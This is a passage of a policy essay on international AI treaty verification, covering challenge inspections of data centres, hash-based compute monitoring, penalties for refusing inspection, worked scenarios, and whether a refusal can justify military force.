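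Other researchers have looked for ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it. They think states could still verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would put special-purpose verification devices in data centres and send the results to a jointly checked facility, which would test them without revealing the underlying data. If this worked, a government could answer the inspectors' question without letting them look around the data centre, and secrecy would be a much weaker excuse for refusing.

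Less work covers the consequences of refusing an inspection. Daley wants states to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and to respond in steps, for example with closer inspection and then by suspending access to each other's markets. He does not specify whether a refusal would be a significant breach. Closer inspection is also a poor penalty for refusal, since the state could refuse that too. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests studying an IAEA programme that gives states nuclear technology, material and training while they remain in good standing. An AI agreement could offer chips or computing time on the same terms and withdraw them after a refusal, though that would mainly influence countries that need the help.

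### Why delay costs more with AI

A disputed tank stays a tank while diplomats argue, but a training run keeps going. The figures in the MIRI draft make it possible to work out how much a hidden cluster could do before the gates open:

| Cluster size, in H100 equivalents | How hard it is to find | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations | Share of that amount completed in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
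| 100,000 | Easy | 2.8 hours | More than eight times over |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 86% |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 9% |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 117 days | 1% |

The 24-hour deadline works fairly well for small clusters, which are the hardest to find, but it is nearly useless against large ones. The five days that Article XI allows for answering a complaint are worse, because 10,000 chips could complete more than four times the banned amount in that time.

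Once a training run is finished, the model can quickly be copied elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and an ordinary fast connection of ten gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 13 minutes. Inspectors who arrive the next day may find the chips and even the model, but they cannot establish that nobody else has a copy. Daley remarks that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after someone has copied the model.

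Compliant states also have more to hide at an AI site than at most missile factories. The same cluster may serve both a chatbot company and an intelligence agency. Daley notes that a monitor could accidentally learn, among other things, how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. Inspection findings about any other country, or about those two when they inspect each other, would therefore reach a foreign intelligence service.

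### Missing data: fault or refusal?

With continuous monitoring, a state can withhold evidence without barring inspectors from a building. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes devices that copy the traffic entering and leaving groups of AI servers. The devices send the outside verifier only hashes, short codes that identify a piece of data without revealing it, while the operator keeps the data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed checking system inside the data centre.

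If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the operator fails the challenge outright. If the data matches but rerunning the computation gives a different result, the mismatch must be investigated, because the operator may have lied about the work or the equipment may have failed. Cankaya does not specify what an investigation would involve, considering it partly a political matter, but wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a procedure that always attributes the mismatch to either error or malice. Operators can easily cheat if they can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, and the agreement collapses if the verifier treats every bug as a violation.

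The hashes also discourage operators from erasing logs, which a 24-hour deadline cannot do. The verifier already holds the hashes, so an operator who deletes a record will fail the challenge if the verifier asks for that record. But records can also be lost when disks fail, so it would be foolish to treat one lost record as a refusal.

An agreement could allow for some faults without treating them as violations. Cankaya proposes an allowance for a different reason, because the verifier's own equipment could leak information through deliberate malfunctions. An allowance for the operator would have to shrink as the data centre grew. Letting 0.1% of a year's monitoring data go missing without penalty would permit gaps totalling nearly nine hours. In that time a centre with 10,000 H100s could do about a third of a banned run, and one with 100,000 could do three. The agreement should therefore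 measure a gap by how much computing could have been done during it.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is the author's own illustration and does not come from any published draft. It assumes an agreement with the MIRI draft's thresholds, an inspectorate that can start a challenge inspection itself, and a standing panel of three. The United States and China would each appoint one member, and those two would choose the third before any dispute arose. The panel would decide by majority whether the request was valid, whether the site stayed frozen, and whether inspectors could enter.

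| Time after notice | What should happen | If the state does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The inspectorate names the site, its evidence and the question it wants answered. The state stops any AI training there, preserves all records and cuts outgoing data to a trickle | The next deadline applies |
| Hour 2 | Observers are watching the exits, data cables and power supply | The refusal counts from now, unless the state shows a physical obstacle |
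| Hour 6 | Inspectors offer at least two forms of managed access. The state may propose another that would answer the same question | The inspectors' offers stand |
| Hour 24 | Inspectors begin work under one of these forms | The state has broken its access duty. The panel presumes that the site holds an undeclared cluster as large as its power supply could run |
| On refusal | No vote takes place | The inspectorate suspends the state's permits for monitored training runs and all deliveries of AI chips to it |
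| Day 7, then monthly | The panel reviews any evidence from the state | The panel lifts the presumption and the suspension if that evidence answers the inspectors' question |
| 48 hours after full access | Permits and deliveries resume if the site stayed frozen | If it did not, the state must first account for the chips that the building could have powered |

If a refusal begins at hour 2, the presumption and the suspension begin then too. Deliberately destroying evidence during the freeze carries the same penalty as a banned training run. Without that rule, a violator could refuse for a week, destroy the evidence and then admit inspectors, and would lose only a few chip deliveries.

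The presumption is deliberately narrow. It covers only the presence of chips in one building, not how they were used, because a refusal combined with a large power supply is reasonable evidence of computers but poor evidence of a particular training run. The state can disprove the presumption by showing what is inside. The request must also meet the conditions courts set for an adverse inference, such as a clear question and fair warning.

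### A violator

Suppose a state has hidden 10,000 H100s in an industrial building and has been training a model on them for 12 hours when the notice arrives. The run is 43% of the way to the banned amount and will reach it in another 16 hours.

If the state obeys, the run stops and the inspectors find an undeclared cluster. The state could also let the observers in, pretend to stop training and finish the run before the inspectors enter at hour 24. But with outgoing data limited to one megabit a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take three months, so the inspectors would still find both the chips and the model in the building. A hidden cable would bypass the limit, and checking for one is a large part of the observers' job.

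The state can instead keep the observers out. The suspension then begins at hour 2, but the run still finishes at hour 16 and the model can be sent out over any cable. The state would lose permits and chip deliveries, but that will not stop a government that believes the finished model will give it a decisive advantage. The clause is much more effective against 1,000 hidden chips at the same stage, because the run would need almost another week, which gives the other parties time to respond.

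### A compliant military site

A navy has a building with 400 racks of ordinary processors that simulate the noise submarines make. From a satellite it looks like an AI data centre. The simulations are not AI training, so they can continue, but the navy does not want foreigners to see how its machines are connected.

The inspectors offer to choose 50 of the building's 400 racks at random. Navy technicians would cover everything in each chosen rack except the processors, which the inspectors would examine. If the building contained 1,000 AI chips, at 32 to a rack, they would fill 32 racks, and the inspectors would have about a 1% chance of missing all of them. The navy could accept this offer and clear itself within a day.

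If the government refused this and every other offer, the panel would presume something false, and the country's AI companies would lose their permits because of a quarrel between the navy and the inspectors. That is as unfair as threatening to delist an honest Chinese retailer over its auditor's papers, and it puts pressure on a government for the same reason. The unfairness is limited because the government can end the suspension by accepting one of the offers or answering the question another way.

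States could avoid most such cases by preparing for them. The MIRI draft already allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities. Each state could register its secret computing sites when it joins and agree on a method for inspecting each one. Refusing an inspection by a method the state had accepted would be much stronger evidence of a violation than refusing one with no agreed method. Harack and colleagues also list keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites as good practice, which would make many of these requests unnecessary.

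### A faulty monitor

A commercial data centre has 100,000 H100s. Its monitoring device stops working for six hours while the chips run at full power, which is long enough to complete two banned training runs. The operator reports the fault within the hour, hands over the device and offers its own records, but without the hashes nobody can be sure those records are genuine.

Nobody has refused anything, so the clause should not apply. But the inspectorate cannot excuse a gap that large. It could rerun a sample of the recorded work and compare the rest with the power readings. This would catch a crude forgery but might miss a careful one.

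Limiting the gap in monitoring in advance would be better. If the chips paused automatically ten minutes after the monitor and its backup both failed, the unmonitored computing could not exceed 6% of a banned run. Pausing everything would cut off customers, so the system could instead slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits promising because running an existing text model requires little data to pass between groups, while training a large one across them requires a lot. An operator that disabled the automatic slowdown would be refusing inspection, and the clause would apply from that moment.

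The verifier may also be at fault. If its devices fail repeatedly, the operator should be able to demand replacements without the demand counting as a refusal.

### Penalties that could bind the United States or China

Few penalties work against a country that can veto them, and suspending chip deliveries would hurt China more than the United States. According to the MIRI draft, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The United States and its partners could therefore withhold a great deal from China, although China is building its own supply chain. China could not stop deliveries to the United States unless Taiwan and the Netherlands agreed to help. Beijing would correctly see a clause that relied on chip deliveries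 alone as a rule that mainly constrained China.

Training permits are more balanced. Under the MIRI draft, any run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may withhold it, so each country can already penalize the other without a vote. This works only while the other country still wants to comply, since a government that has decided to break the agreement openly can train without approval. But a government that refuses one inspection usually wants to keep the rest of the agreement, and losing every permit for large training runs would be a serious penalty for keeping one building closed.

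Suspending market access, as Daley suggests, would hurt both economies, so each government would be tempted to put it off. A threat to respond in kind is more credible. When Russia stopped sending data under New START, the United States stopped sending its own. The same response would suit monitoring data and inspection rights under an AI agreement, but it should not extend to the training limits. If the limits are meant to prevent a danger to everyone, a country that abandons them to punish its rival also endangers itself.

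The MIRI draft mentions stronger devices as options for parties that fear a withdrawal. Each country could install switches that permanently shut off the other's declared clusters, or new chips could need regular licences from several parties to keep working. Licences are a better response to a refused inspection than switches, because they lapse unless someone renews them and can be reissued once access resumes. But they would give each country control over part of its rival's economy, and an attacker who took over the licensing system could do enormous damage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises caution with any verification tool that doubles as a means of enforcement, for instance by requiring several parties to approve its use. That safeguard would again give the suspected state a veto if it is one of those parties. Licences would also not affect chips made before the system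 existed.

None of these penalties can be harsher than the consequences of leaving the agreement. The MIRI draft sets severe terms for withdrawal, requiring a departing state to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large AI clusters. A small country might have to comply, but nobody could force the United States or China to. For either of them, the consequence of leaving is whatever the other would do in response, and the penalty for refusing an inspection has to be milder than that.

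### Refusal as grounds for force

Article XII lets the party that wants to act judge for itself whether it has "credible evidence". The Council reviews a strike only afterwards, and if it needs consensus to find against the attacker, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The version of Article XII in *If Anyone Builds It* has the same test but requires the Council to report its review to a conference of all the parties, which would at least embarrass an attacker that had acted on bad evidence.

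Article II of the MIRI draft also increases the risk by treating any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. This is reasonable once someone has proved that an illegal run took place, because motives are hard to prove. In a crisis, though, a government could infer a run from a refused inspection, assume the aim from the run, and treat the result as credible evidence, even though it had only the refusal to go on. The United States and Britain went to war with Iraq in 2003 on similar reasoning, after deciding for themselves what its obstruction meant.

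MIRI's researchers reply that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, and that states which believed this would use force whatever a treaty said. Writing the power to use force into the treaty makes the threat clearer and allows limits on it, such as requiring an attacking state to say publicly what would make it stop. If the danger is that large, waiting for proof of a violation could also be fatal.

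But the same reasoning would justify an attack on almost any suspicion, even without a refusal. Between nuclear-armed states, a strike on a data centre could itself start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. Threatening to attack states that refuse inspection also makes a refusal weaker evidence of a violation. Suppose that one suspected site in five holds a violation, and that 80% of violators and 5% of compliant states refuse inspection. A refusal then raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 80%. If fear of attack leads 40% of compliant states to refuse, because an inspection report would help an enemy choose its targets, a refusal raises the probability to only 33%.

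The draft's precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Inspectors lost access after both. The drafters cite these cases to show that states do take such measures, but concede that a precedent does not prove that a measure works.

An agreement could address the problem with one sentence stating that neither a refusal nor a presumption based on one is credible evidence for the purposes of Article XII. A government that wanted to use force would then need independent evidence of a banned training run, such as a whistleblower's documents or network traffic typical of training. The sentence would not restrain a government that believed its survival was at stake, but that government could no longer claim that the treaty had authorised it to attack because an inspection was refused.
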